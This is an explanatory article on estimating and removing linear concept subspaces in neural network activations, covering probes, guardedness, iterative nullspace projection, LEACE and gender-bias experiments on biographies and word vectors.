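# Finding the Linear Subspace That Carries a Concept in a Neural Network's Activations

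## What it means for a subspace to carry a concept

Each layer of a neural network computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for the whole input or for each word in it. A concept is a property of the input with defined values, such as the gender of the person in a biography or the part of speech of a word. A concept subspace is a set of directions in the space of activations, together with all their linear combinations, where researchers propose that the network represents the concept.

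Someone studying a language model may want to know whether it uses part of speech to predict the next word. Someone building a classifier for job applications may want to remove gender from the activations before the classifier uses them. Both need to find the right subspace, but different methods often return different subspaces for the same concept in the same activations, partly because they are based on different definitions of "carrying a concept."

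### Directions, covariance and projection

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show most of the operations. In this example, the activation is $x = (3, 2)$. A direction is a vector whose length does not matter. It is usually scaled to length 1, as in $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results: $u \cdot x = 0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 2 = 3.4$. This is how far $x$ extends along $u$. A dot product of zero means that two vectors are at right angles.

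A linear probe takes an activation $x$ and computes $w \cdot x + b$, where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are learned. It predicts one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Moving $x$ at right angles to $w$ doesn't change the result, and all the directions of such movement form a subspace called the probe's nullspace. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of some chosen directions. In three dimensions, $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ span a plane that contains $(3,2,0)$ but not $(3,2,1)$.

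Covariance describes how a collection of activations spreads. The four activations $(2,1)$, $(-2,-1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ have the average $(0,0)$. The variance of the first coordinate is its mean square, $(4+4+1+1)/4 = 2.5$, and that of the second is 1. The covariance of the two is the mean of their products, $(2+2-1-1)/4 = 0.5$, and the covariance matrix collects all of these:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

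Whitening changes the coordinates so that the data have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Suppose the data have two coordinates, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The data then spread most along the diagonal $(1,1)$, with variance 1.8, and least along the other diagonal $(1,-1)$, with variance 0.2. Dividing the component along each diagonal by its standard deviation (about 1.34 and 0.45) whitens the data.

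A projection maps each point onto a subspace, and applying it again changes nothing. Suppose we want to remove the direction $(1,0)$ from $x = (3,2)$. An orthogonal projection keeps the component at right angles to the removed direction, which gives $(0,2)$. An oblique projection removes the same direction but keeps the component along a line at some other angle, such as the diagonal through $(1,1)$. Since $(3,2) = (1,0) + (2,2)$, the result is $(2,2)$. The orthogonal projection moves the point by 3, while the oblique one moves it by only 1.

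An orthogonal projection gives the nearest point only on the line it projects onto, so an oblique projection onto a different line can move $x$ less. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) relied on the nearest-point property in *Null It Out* when they chose orthogonal projections for iterative nullspace projection, which removes classifier directions one after another. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) point out in *LEACE*, a paper on a one-step method of removal, that removing a concept fixes only the directions that must vanish, so we can choose the subspace that remains. The diagonal is a good choice if the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together and a bad one otherwise. For example, it would move $(3,-2)$ by 5. The angle of the projection also determines how much of $x$ counts as lying inside the removed subspace, which is 3 in the orthogonal case and 1 in the oblique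 case.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. It goes back to word vectors, in which the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Elhage and colleagues popularised a simple statement of it in 2022: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

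The survey distinguishes a strong version, which says that networks represent all their features this way, from a weak version, which says that they represent some of them this way. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because its defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample to the strong version. The study trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a single state vector, to repeat up to nine random symbols. Networks with a state of 1,024 numbers had a separate linear subspace for each position in the sequence. Swapping the contents of these subspaces between two inputs swapped the corresponding symbols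 in the output with 100% accuracy. In networks with only 48 or 64 numbers, the same procedure had 0% accuracy, although these networks still repeated 95% and 97% of sequences correctly. They stored each position at its own order of magnitude, much as a single decimal number holds both a tens digit and a units digit. Edits that accounted for those magnitudes worked 83% and 87% of the time. The networks were tiny and the task artificial, so the result is weak evidence of how common such codes are in large language models.

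Some concepts are arranged in a circle, which needs two dimensions but still lies in a linear subspace. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such a ring for the days of the week in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) have since found that the ring behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous circle.

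Lee and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the hypothesis is true in general. A claim needs a named model, a named layer, a defined concept and a dataset. GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. In a network trained on move lists from the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at distinguishing black stones from white, but 99% accurate on the same boards when the concept was redefined as the current player's stones versus the opponent's.

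### Predictable inside, absent outside, used by the model

Even with all four of these fixed, the statement that a subspace carries a concept can mean at least three different things.

Saying that a subspace carries a concept may mean that a probe given only the part of each activation inside the subspace predicts the concept about as well as a probe given the whole activation. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, call the first probe's accuracy retention. The claim may also mean that a probe given only what is left after removing the subspace does no better than always guessing the most frequent class. They call this probe's accuracy leakage.

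High retention does not guarantee low leakage, because a network can hold the same information twice. If two coordinates both equal the label, either one predicts it perfectly, and removing one leaves the other intact. Naowarat and colleagues found something close to this in the language model BERT. Using activations for short biographies, they estimated one gender subspace from the weights of an ordinary classifier and another with LEACE. Retention was as high as possible for both, so it could not distinguish them. Leakage was near its minimum for the LEACE subspace, but a probe could still recover a good deal about gender from outside the classifier's subspace.

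On the strongest reading, a subspace carries a concept if the model uses the subspace to produce its output. Lee and colleagues express this as a condition on interventions, where changing the part of the activation that represents the concept should change the output as it would for an input with the other value. Neither kind of probe accuracy can establish this, because a subspace could hold all the information about a concept even if every later weight that acts on it is zero, in which case editing the subspace would not change the output.

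The layer where a concept is easiest to predict need not be the layer where removing it harms the model's performance most. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how much worse the model became at filling in missing words. Performance dropped most when they erased it from layer 11, while previous work with linear probes had found part of speech easiest to predict at earlier layers.

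### Two definitions of linear guardedness

The claim that nothing about the concept remains outside the subspace needs a precise criterion, and the literature has two, both called guardedness. Ravfogel and colleagues define it by accuracy. A set of activations is linearly guarded for a concept if no linear classifier can predict the concept from them more accurately than always guessing the majority class, which is 50% accuracy when there are two equally frequent classes.

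Belrose and colleagues replace accuracy with a family of losses. A loss is a penalty for a prediction, and it is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their penalties. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is convex; counting errors is not. Activations $x$ linearly guard the labels $z$ if, for every non-negative convex loss $L$, the best linear predictor does no better than the best constant:

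$$\inf_{W,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(Wx+b,\ z)\big] \;=\; \inf_{b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(b,\ z)\big]$$

They prove that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

Neither definition implies the other, as two small cases with a single coordinate show. In the first, 90% of inputs belong to a common class and 10% to a rare one. The coordinate is 1 for 40% of the common inputs and 60% of the rare ones, and 0 for the rest. Even when the coordinate is 1, an input has an 86% probability of belonging to the common class, so no classifier beats always guessing that class, and the data are guarded in the 2020 sense. But the class means are 0.4 and 0.6, and a predictor that outputs probabilities can use that difference to make better predictions, so the data are not guarded in the 2023 sense.

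The reverse case can occur with two equally frequent classes, where the first has the value $-1$ nine times in ten and $9$ otherwise, and the second has $1$ nine times in ten and $-9$ otherwise. Both means are zero, so the 2023 condition holds, but a cut-off at zero still classifies 90% of the inputs correctly. Such skewed data are probably rare, and the 2023 version has the advantage of reducing to a comparison of means. Both versions concern only linear predictors, so a nonlinear predictor may still succeed when either holds.

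### An example in two coordinates

Few real cases allow exact answers, so it helps to have an artificial one that does. Two classes are equally frequent. Their mean activations are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and within each class the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with covariance

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The total covariance, computed with the labels ignored, is the within-class covariance plus the covariance of the class means. The overall mean is $(0,0)$ and the class means deviate from it by $1$ and $-1$ in the first coordinate only, which adds 1 to the first variance:

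$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first coordinate alone gives 84.1% accuracy, because a cut-off at zero lies one standard deviation from each class mean. The second coordinate alone gives 50%, since it has the same distribution in both classes, but it may still be relevant to the concept.

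It is not irrelevant to a classifier. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, linear discriminant analysis gives the best weights, which are the inverse of $\Sigma$ times the mean difference:

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

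The score $x_1 - 0.8\,x_2$ has mean $1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other. Its variance within a class is $1 + 0.64 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.36$, so its standard deviation is 0.6. The cut-off at zero now lies $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$ standard deviations from each mean, and the accuracy is 95.2%. The second coordinate helps because it is correlated with the noise in the first, so subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate cancels most of that noise. No classifier, linear or not, can do better here, since the optimal boundary between Gaussian classes with equal covariance is a straight line.

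The example therefore has two natural candidates for "the concept direction": the mean difference $(2,0)$ and the classifier weights $(1,-0.8)$, about 39 degrees apart. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that these are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. The mean difference is a displacement in activation space, and the weights are a way of measuring activations. If we double the scale of the first coordinate, the mean difference becomes $(4,0)$, but the weights must become $(0.5,-0.8)$ to give the same scores. The angle between them therefore depends on the units.

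### Estimating with and without labels

A supervised method receives activations, each labelled with the concept's value. In the example, the labels make it possible to compute the class means and the within-class covariance separately, and the best classifier needs only these. However, someone must have thought of the concept beforehand and labelled the data.

An unsupervised method receives only the activations. If it uses only their covariance, it has the total matrix with entries 2, 0.8 and 1, which a single Gaussian cloud with no classes could also have. The full distribution contains more information. In the example, a histogram along $(1,-0.8)$ has two humps, though they merge into one along the first coordinate. A person still has to work out what the directions returned by such a method represent. Naowarat and colleagues left principal components and sparse autoencoders, two of the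 main unsupervised tools, out of their comparison because these may find an interpretable subspace but can't be aimed at a concept chosen in advance. Contrast pairs, inputs that differ as far as possible only in the concept, fall between supervised and unsupervised methods, since the researcher chooses the concept by constructing the pairs but need not say which member of a pair has which value.

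## Choosing the labels, the layer and the data

Before estimating a subspace, a researcher has to decide how to label the inputs, which activations to collect and how many texts to use. A supervised method finds directions that separate inputs with different labels, so if the labels track something other than the concept, the subspace will too.

### Where the labels come from

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested iterative nullspace projection on the GloVe vectors of the 150,000 most common words. Most of these words have no gender to look up, so the researchers computed the labels from the vectors. They subtracted the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" and projected each word's vector onto the difference. The 7,500 words furthest towards "he" became the male class, the 7,500 furthest towards "she" the female class, and 7,500 words with projections near zero the neutral class.

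A linear classifier then distinguished male from female words with 100% accuracy. This was inevitable because a cut-off along the he–she direction had defined the two classes, so the result is not evidence that GloVe represents gender linearly. The experiment can only find other directions that correlate with the he–she direction. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly say that earlier methods removed the he–she direction itself, while theirs removes all directions that predict the labels it produces. If the he–she direction also reflects something besides gender, such as how common the two pronouns are, the labels will reflect it too.

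Labels that come from outside the activations avoid this circularity. Several experiments in later sections use short biographies from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). The researchers collected them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by searching for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. The task is to predict the occupation from the rest of the biography. The binary gender label comes from the pronouns. The original collection had 397,340 texts and 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. Ravfogel and colleagues used a version with 393,423 texts because some biographies had disappeared from the web.

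Since pronouns define the label, a probe can succeed by detecting a single "she". De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr", and trained gender classifiers on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations. A classifier that used only which words appear in the text still reached 65.5% accuracy, and a recurrent network, which relied on words such as "husband" and "mother", reached 68.2%. A subspace estimated from the edited texts has to represent these subtler cues, when it might otherwise mostly represent pronouns.

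The same work defines the measure of bias that many removal experiments report, the true-positive-rate gap. The true positive rate for gender $g$ and occupation $y$ is the share of people with that gender and occupation whom the classifier assigns to the right occupation. The gap is the difference between the two genders, where $g'$ is the other gender:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y} = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid G=g,\ Y=y), \qquad \mathrm{Gap}_{g,y} = \mathrm{TPR}_{g,y} - \mathrm{TPR}_{g',y}$$

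One classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 percentage points for women. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the classifier recognised, so using it for recruitment would have made the imbalance worse. Ravfogel and colleagues summarise the gaps for all 28 occupations by taking their root mean square, so that positive and negative gaps don't cancel out. For a classifier on BERT activations, this was 0.184 before they removed anything from the activations. A classifier with a small gap may still use gender. The recurrent network of De-Arteaga and colleagues gave weight to the word "women" even in occupations with little or no gap.

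### Layer and token position

A concept is easier to predict at some layers and tokens (words or pieces of words) than at others. In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026), linear probes predicted which of four grammatical constructions a sentence used. Their accuracy was near chance (25%) in layer 1 and above 90% from layer 2 onwards.

The choice of token can also make a large difference. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), the probes for short-term versus long-term choices initially used the newline at the end of the prompt. This token is the same in every prompt and contains only what the model has copied there from earlier tokens. Moving to the last token of the choice increased the length of the mean difference from 2.62 to 30.30 and the best probe's accuracy from about 93% to 99.2%.

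However, the end of the prompt is sometimes a good place to probe. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), probes for a model's preferences between tasks worked better on the tokens around the end of the user's message, including the final newline, than on an average over the task's text. The two results don't strictly conflict, because this one compares the end of the prompt with an average over many tokens, not with the last token of a choice. Probes from the middle and later layers pointed in nearly the same direction whichever position they came from, so the position mainly affected how well they predicted.

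Researchers usually fit probes at many layers and several positions and choose among them on held-out data. The best of many probes can look good by luck, or because it detects something trivial. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses 480 probes to predict whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use, one for each combination of 80 layers and six training sets. The study compares them with random directions that have matching statistics, and with simple classifiers that use only the prompt's length or its special tokens. Even with such controls, choosing the best probe finds only the layer where the concept is easiest to predict. In BERT, part of speech was easiest to predict at a different layer from the one where erasing it did the most harm.

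### Natural text or contrast pairs

In natural text, the concept correlates with many other properties. Contrast pairs remove these correlations, but they also narrow what the labels mean. De-Arteaga and colleagues made something close to contrast pairs by removing first names from the test biographies and swapping the pronouns and titles. The predicted occupation changed for 4.6% to 12.2% of biographies, depending on the classifier. They point out that the new prediction may not be the one the classifier would make if the person had been of the other gender, because other parts of the biography would probably have been different too.

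A subspace estimated from such pairs would represent the explicit gender words and could miss everything else that reveals gender. This is an advantage when studying how a model uses pronouns. Natural text is the better choice for preventing a hiring system from inferring gender, because a subspace estimated from pairs would miss much of the information the system could use.

If the text is artificial, a third option is to randomise the other properties. In *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), each prompt lists 20 objects and the boxes that contain them. Because the objects appear in a random order, a probe that predicts the object in a box cannot succeed by detecting the position in the list.

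### How many examples

The more coordinates an activation has, the more examples it takes to estimate a direction accurately. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give a rough calculation for a concept with two values. Suppose that we whiten the activations, so that each coordinate has a variance of about 1 within each class, and estimate the mean difference from $n$ examples, a proportion $p$ of them in one class. The error in each coordinate has variance

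$$\frac{1}{np} + \frac{1}{n(1-p)} = \frac{1}{np(1-p)}$$

Removing the estimated direction leaves the errors in the other $d-1$ directions. If the true difference is much larger than the error, the remaining difference has a squared length of about $(d-1)/\big(np(1-p)\big)$.

With 768 coordinates and 20,000 examples split equally between the classes, this is $767/5000 \approx 0.15$. A linear score along the remaining difference would rank a random member of one class above a random member of the other class 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If only 5% of the examples belong to the rarer class, the figure rises to 74%. A real classifier would do worse, because it would have to estimate the remaining direction from its own data. The calculation still shows that the size of the rarer class matters more than the total number of examples. *Shifting Mechanisms* uses 20,000 training examples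 for 1,280 coordinates.

### Features that only correlate with the concept

Even with plenty of accurate labels, a probe may use features that aren't part of the concept. If gender correlates with profession, a gender probe can become more accurate by using information about profession. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use this information even when the gender features alone give 100% accuracy.

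Their proof assumes that gender and profession have separate coordinates, and that training maximises the margin, the distance from the classifier's boundary to the nearest example. Logistic classifiers approach the same solution if they train for long enough on separable data. Suppose the first coordinate represents gender and the second profession, with women at $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ and men at $(-1,-1)$ and $(-3,1)$. The sign of the first coordinate identifies everyone's gender, but a probe that uses only this coordinate has a margin of 1, set by the examples at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. With the weights $(1,1)$, every example is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ from the boundary, so maximising the margin leads to these weights even though they depend equally on profession. This can happen even if profession agrees with gender only for the examples nearest the gender-only probe's boundary.

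Using this probe to remove gender damages the information about profession. Projecting onto its nullspace, as iterative nullspace projection does, changes the activation $(g,p)$ to

$$\left(\frac{g-p}{2},\ \frac{p-g}{2}\right)$$

For example, two people might both have a profession value of 1 but gender values of 3 and −3. After the projection, their profession values are −1 and 2. A classifier that used only the sign of the profession coordinate would treat them the same before the projection but differently after it.

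Kumar and colleagues tested for the same effect on three datasets of real text and one synthetic dataset. In the first real dataset, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was whether the second sentence contains negation words. The other two were tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept. Kumar and colleagues varied how often the task and concept labels agreed, starting from 50%, where the two are uncorrelated. The task classifier had trained only on examples with a single value of the concept, so using the concept would not have helped it during training, and removing the concept should not have affected it.

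But the classifier's accuracy on contradictions fell to chance at every level of correlation above zero, and its accuracy on the tweets fell below 60%. On the synthetic text, its accuracy eventually fell to chance even without a correlation, but faster when the correlation was stronger. Stopping the removal earlier did not solve the problem. With 80% agreement on the synthetic text, the classifier already depended more on the concept than it had originally when its accuracy began to drop. These tests kept the classifier fixed, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues retrain its last layer after the removal, which may restore some of the lost accuracy.

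Shauli Ravfogel, who led the work on iterative nullspace projection, has replied publicly that such constructions certainly exist, but that the methods are effective in practice and there are ways to test how robust the resulting subspace is. His reply answers the theorem reasonably well but the experiments less well, since three of them used real text. However, the damage increased with the correlation between the labels, and researchers can often reduce that correlation by balancing their data.

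They can also check whether a probe relies on the correlation. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a second probe on examples that all have the same task label, so the task label can't help predict the concept. Both probes then classify the examples that go against the correlation, such as male nurses and female surgeons. If $A$ is the first probe's accuracy on these examples and $A^*$ is the second's, the spuriousness score is $|1 - A/A^*|$. This score was close to its maximum of 1 for some of the probes that iterative nullspace projection trained on the synthetic text.

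### Guarded overall but predictable among nurses

Both definitions of guardedness concern the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a set of biographies may be guarded for gender even though a probe trained only on the nurses can still predict it. To see how, suppose that 80% of the men in a dataset are surgeons and 20% are nurses, while for the women it is the other way round. After removal, one coordinate has these averages:

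| | Nurses | Surgeons | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Men | −6 | 4 | 2 |

The averages for all women and all men are equal, so this coordinate guards gender in the 2023 sense. Among nurses, however, the averages for women and men differ by 6. We could remove that difference by giving nurses of both genders an average of 0 and surgeons of both genders an average of 10, but then the overall average would be 8 for men and 2 for women.

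He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when a two-valued task label correlates with the concept. Suppose a linear score averages $g_1$ for surgeons and $g_0$ for nurses, regardless of gender. The averages for men and women then differ by $\beta(g_1 - g_0)$, where $\beta$ is the share of men who are surgeons minus the share of women who are. In the example, the difference is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. It is zero only if $\beta$ is zero or the score no longer distinguishes surgeons from nurses. The same conflict applies to projections designed to preserve the task label while guarding the concept overall.

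For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues aimed to guard gender within professions. In each round, they trained the gender probe only on people from one randomly chosen profession. The proof implies that if two professions have different proportions of women, guarding gender within each would rule out guarding it overall, unless the professions also became linearly indistinguishable.

He and colleagues studied what happens when hospitals share activations computed from chest X-rays. The recipients should be able to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) but not learn whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of 19,237 images, 3,196 showed a pneumothorax, 1,423 showed a tube, and 1,253 showed both. Knowing the diagnosis therefore helps a recipient much in predicting whether there is a tube, and the researchers call this imputation. They use conditional leakage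 to mean what a recipient can learn about the tube from the activations among patients with the same diagnosis.

They fitted LEACE on one group of patients, trained classifiers to detect the tube on a second, and tested them on a third. They also tried a task-conditional version of LEACE, which uses a single projection to remove the mean difference between patients with and without a tube within each diagnosis. The results are AUROC values, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance:

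| | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |

Predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone would score 0.886. After LEACE, the score across all patients was below that, so a check of the whole population would have missed that the tube was still fairly easy to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. The task-conditional version leaked about as much, but it preserved far more of the linear information about pneumothorax.

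Most of this leakage is nonlinear, which neither version is meant to prevent. To isolate the linear part expected from the proof, He and colleagues fitted both versions on the same activations that they released. A linear classifier then reached 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, against 0.502 and 0.483 after the task-conditional version, so the expected effect was present but small. On new patients, the linear classifier did slightly better after the task-conditional version than after LEACE, probably because only about 100 images showed a tube but no pneumothorax, which is few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions.

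They repeated the comparison on 85 pairs of facial attributes in celebrity photographs. The task-conditional version preserved more task information when the two attributes correlated strongly, but its advantage across all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It is most useful when the correlation is strong and every combination of task label and concept has enough examples.

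### Control tasks

A probe can also perform well because it has memorised the labels. If most occurrences of a word have the same part of speech, a probe only needs to recognise the word and remember its tag. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and training the same kind of probe on the random tags. The probe's selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

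They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on random tags, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer was 97.3% accurate on the real tags and 92.8% accurate on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Its slightly higher accuracy on the real tags is therefore poor evidence that the activations contain more information about part of speech than a linear probe can find. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe on the second layer was slightly less accurate on the real tags, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4.

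Random tags are an imperfect comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task rewards pure memorisation because it gives each word only one tag, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its method, which uses prompts to extract the labels from the model, was 74.48% accurate on random tags. By this measure, it was the least selective probe in the study, but another test suggested the opposite.

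Control tasks also can't detect the problem that Kumar and colleagues describe. A gender probe that relies on profession may do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, and so have high selectivity. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore gives high selectivity too much weight in treating it as a sign that the activations encode the concept.

A control can test whether a particular correlation alone explains a probe's performance by preserving that correlation and randomising everything else. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right result when researchers insert it elsewhere. Activations from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. One control shuffles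 the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they were detecting more than position.

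## Removing classifier directions one at a time

A linear probe's weights give a first estimate of a concept's direction. After we remove that direction from the activations, a newly trained probe can usually still predict the concept. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore keeps training probes and removing their directions until a new probe can no longer predict the concept. Its estimate of the concept subspace is the span of the removed directions.

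### The procedure

Suppose that the concept has two values. Ravfogel and colleagues train a linear probe, scale its weights $w_1$ to length 1, and apply this projection to every activation:

$$P_1 = I - w_1 w_1^\top$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $w_1 w_1^\top x$ is the component of $x$ along $w_1$. The projected activations all lie in the probe's nullspace, so the probe gives the same output for every input. The procedure then trains a second probe, with weights $w_2$, on the projected activations and projects out $w_2$ as well. It stops when a new probe does no better than always guessing the majority class, or after a fixed number of rounds. If the concept has more than two values, the probe has a weight vector for each value, and each round projects out all of these vectors.

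Successive probes are at right angles to each other. Gradient training changes a linear probe's weights by adding multiples of the training activations. In the second round, none of these activations has a component along $w_1$, so weights that start at zero never acquire one. The product $w_2 w_2^\top w_1 w_1^\top$ is then zero, and the two projections combine into

$$P_2 P_1 = I - w_1 w_1^\top - w_2 w_2^\top$$

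Their order therefore makes no difference, and each round removes exactly one more direction.

In practice, multiplying hundreds of projections accumulates rounding errors, and probes whose training starts from other weights may not be exactly orthogonal. Ravfogel and colleagues avoid both problems by adding up the matrices $w_i w_i^\top$ and finding the nullspace of the sum. Writing $N$ for a nullspace, they use the identity

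$$N(w_1) \cap \dots \cap N(w_n) = N\big(w_1 w_1^\top + \dots + w_n w_n^\top\big)$$

If the matrix $w_1 w_1^\top + \dots + w_n w_n^\top$ maps $x$ to zero, then $x$ has no component along any of the probe directions $w_i$. This is because multiplying the matrix by $x^\top$ on the left and $x$ on the right gives $(w_1 \cdot x)^2 + \dots + (w_n \cdot x)^2$, which is zero only if every $w_i \cdot x$ is zero. After each round, the method recomputes the projection from all the probes so far and applies it to the original activations.

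They also prove that a round changes the distance between two activations by at most the difference between their components along the removed direction. Two activations with the same component therefore stay the same distance apart. This limits the damage from one round, but the changes can add up over hundreds of rounds. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the removed direction represents only the concept.

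### Two rounds in two coordinates

In the two-coordinate example, the class means are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. The best probe has weights proportional to $(1,-0.8)$ and is 95.2% accurate. Removing this direction moves every activation onto the line through the origin and $(0.8,1)$. For example, the point $(3,2)$ moves to about $(2.15, 2.68)$.

The position along this line is proportional to $0.8\,x_1 + x_2$, which has mean $0.8$ in one class and $-0.8$ in the other. Its variance within each class is $0.64 + 1 + 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 2.92$, so its standard deviation is about 1.71. Each mean is $0.8/1.71 \approx 0.47$ standard deviations from zero, so a new probe with its cut-off at zero is 68% accurate. Only one direction is left, so the second round must remove it, which sets every activation to $(0,0)$.

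INLP has now reduced accuracy to chance (50%) by removing every coordinate. Removing only the first would have had the same effect on accuracy and left the second intact.

### Gender in word vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on GloVe vectors, using the labels they had computed from the he–she direction. They ran 35 rounds with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that maximises the margin. A linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, but a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel was at chance. The network's success might be expected, since INLP targets only linear prediction.

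One experiment tested whether learning the directions matters by comparing ten rounds of INLP with removing ten hand-picked directions, the differences between pairs such as "mother" and "father". A linear classifier's accuracy was 54.4% after INLP and 80.7% after removing the hand-picked directions. The comparison may have favoured INLP somewhat, because its probe distinguished male, female and neutral words, so each round could remove up to three directions rather than one. Still, removing the hand-picked directions clearly left much of the information a linear classifier can use.

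The projection also changed how the words group together. Before the projection, splitting the vectors into two clusters without using the labels reproduced the male and female classes perfectly. Afterwards, the match was 0.31% on a scale where 100% is perfect. Associations between men's or women's names and topics such as careers or the arts were no longer statistically significant. But words that started with a similar gender bias often remained neighbours. For each profession, the researchers counted how many of its 100 nearest neighbours had originally been on the male or female side. The correlation between this count and the profession's original bias fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

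Other information seemed to survive well. The nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words barely changed, and the similarities between vectors matched human judgements better than before, with the correlation on the SimLex-999 word similarity test rising from 0.373 to 0.489. Ravfogel and colleagues found this improvement puzzling, since the projection can only remove information. They suggest that many words have a large gender component that is irrelevant to how people judge similarity. First names changed more than ordinary words. For example, the nearest neighbour of "robert" changed from "richard" to "pattinson".

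### Gender in biographies and race in tweets

INLP can also make a classifier's decisions less dependent on a concept. The researchers take a trained network, apply the projection just before its last linear layer, and retrain that layer on the projected activations. Since the layer is linear, it cannot recover a concept that linear classifiers can no longer predict from those activations.

For the biographies, they ran 300 rounds on BERT activations. They also tried two simpler representations of the text, the counts of its words and the sum of its FastText word vectors. The gap is the root-mean-square true-positive-rate gap:

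| | Rounds | Profession accuracy before | After | Gap before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| FastText | 150 | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

For BERT, the gap fell by almost half, and accuracy fell by 5.7 percentage points. The correlation between the gap for women in a profession and the share of women there also fell, from 0.883 to 0.470. With word counts, where the projection's effect on individual words is visible, the largest changes were to titles and pronouns such as "ms." and "his". "Specializes" and "practices" were also among the most affected words, probably because they correlate with gender in these data.

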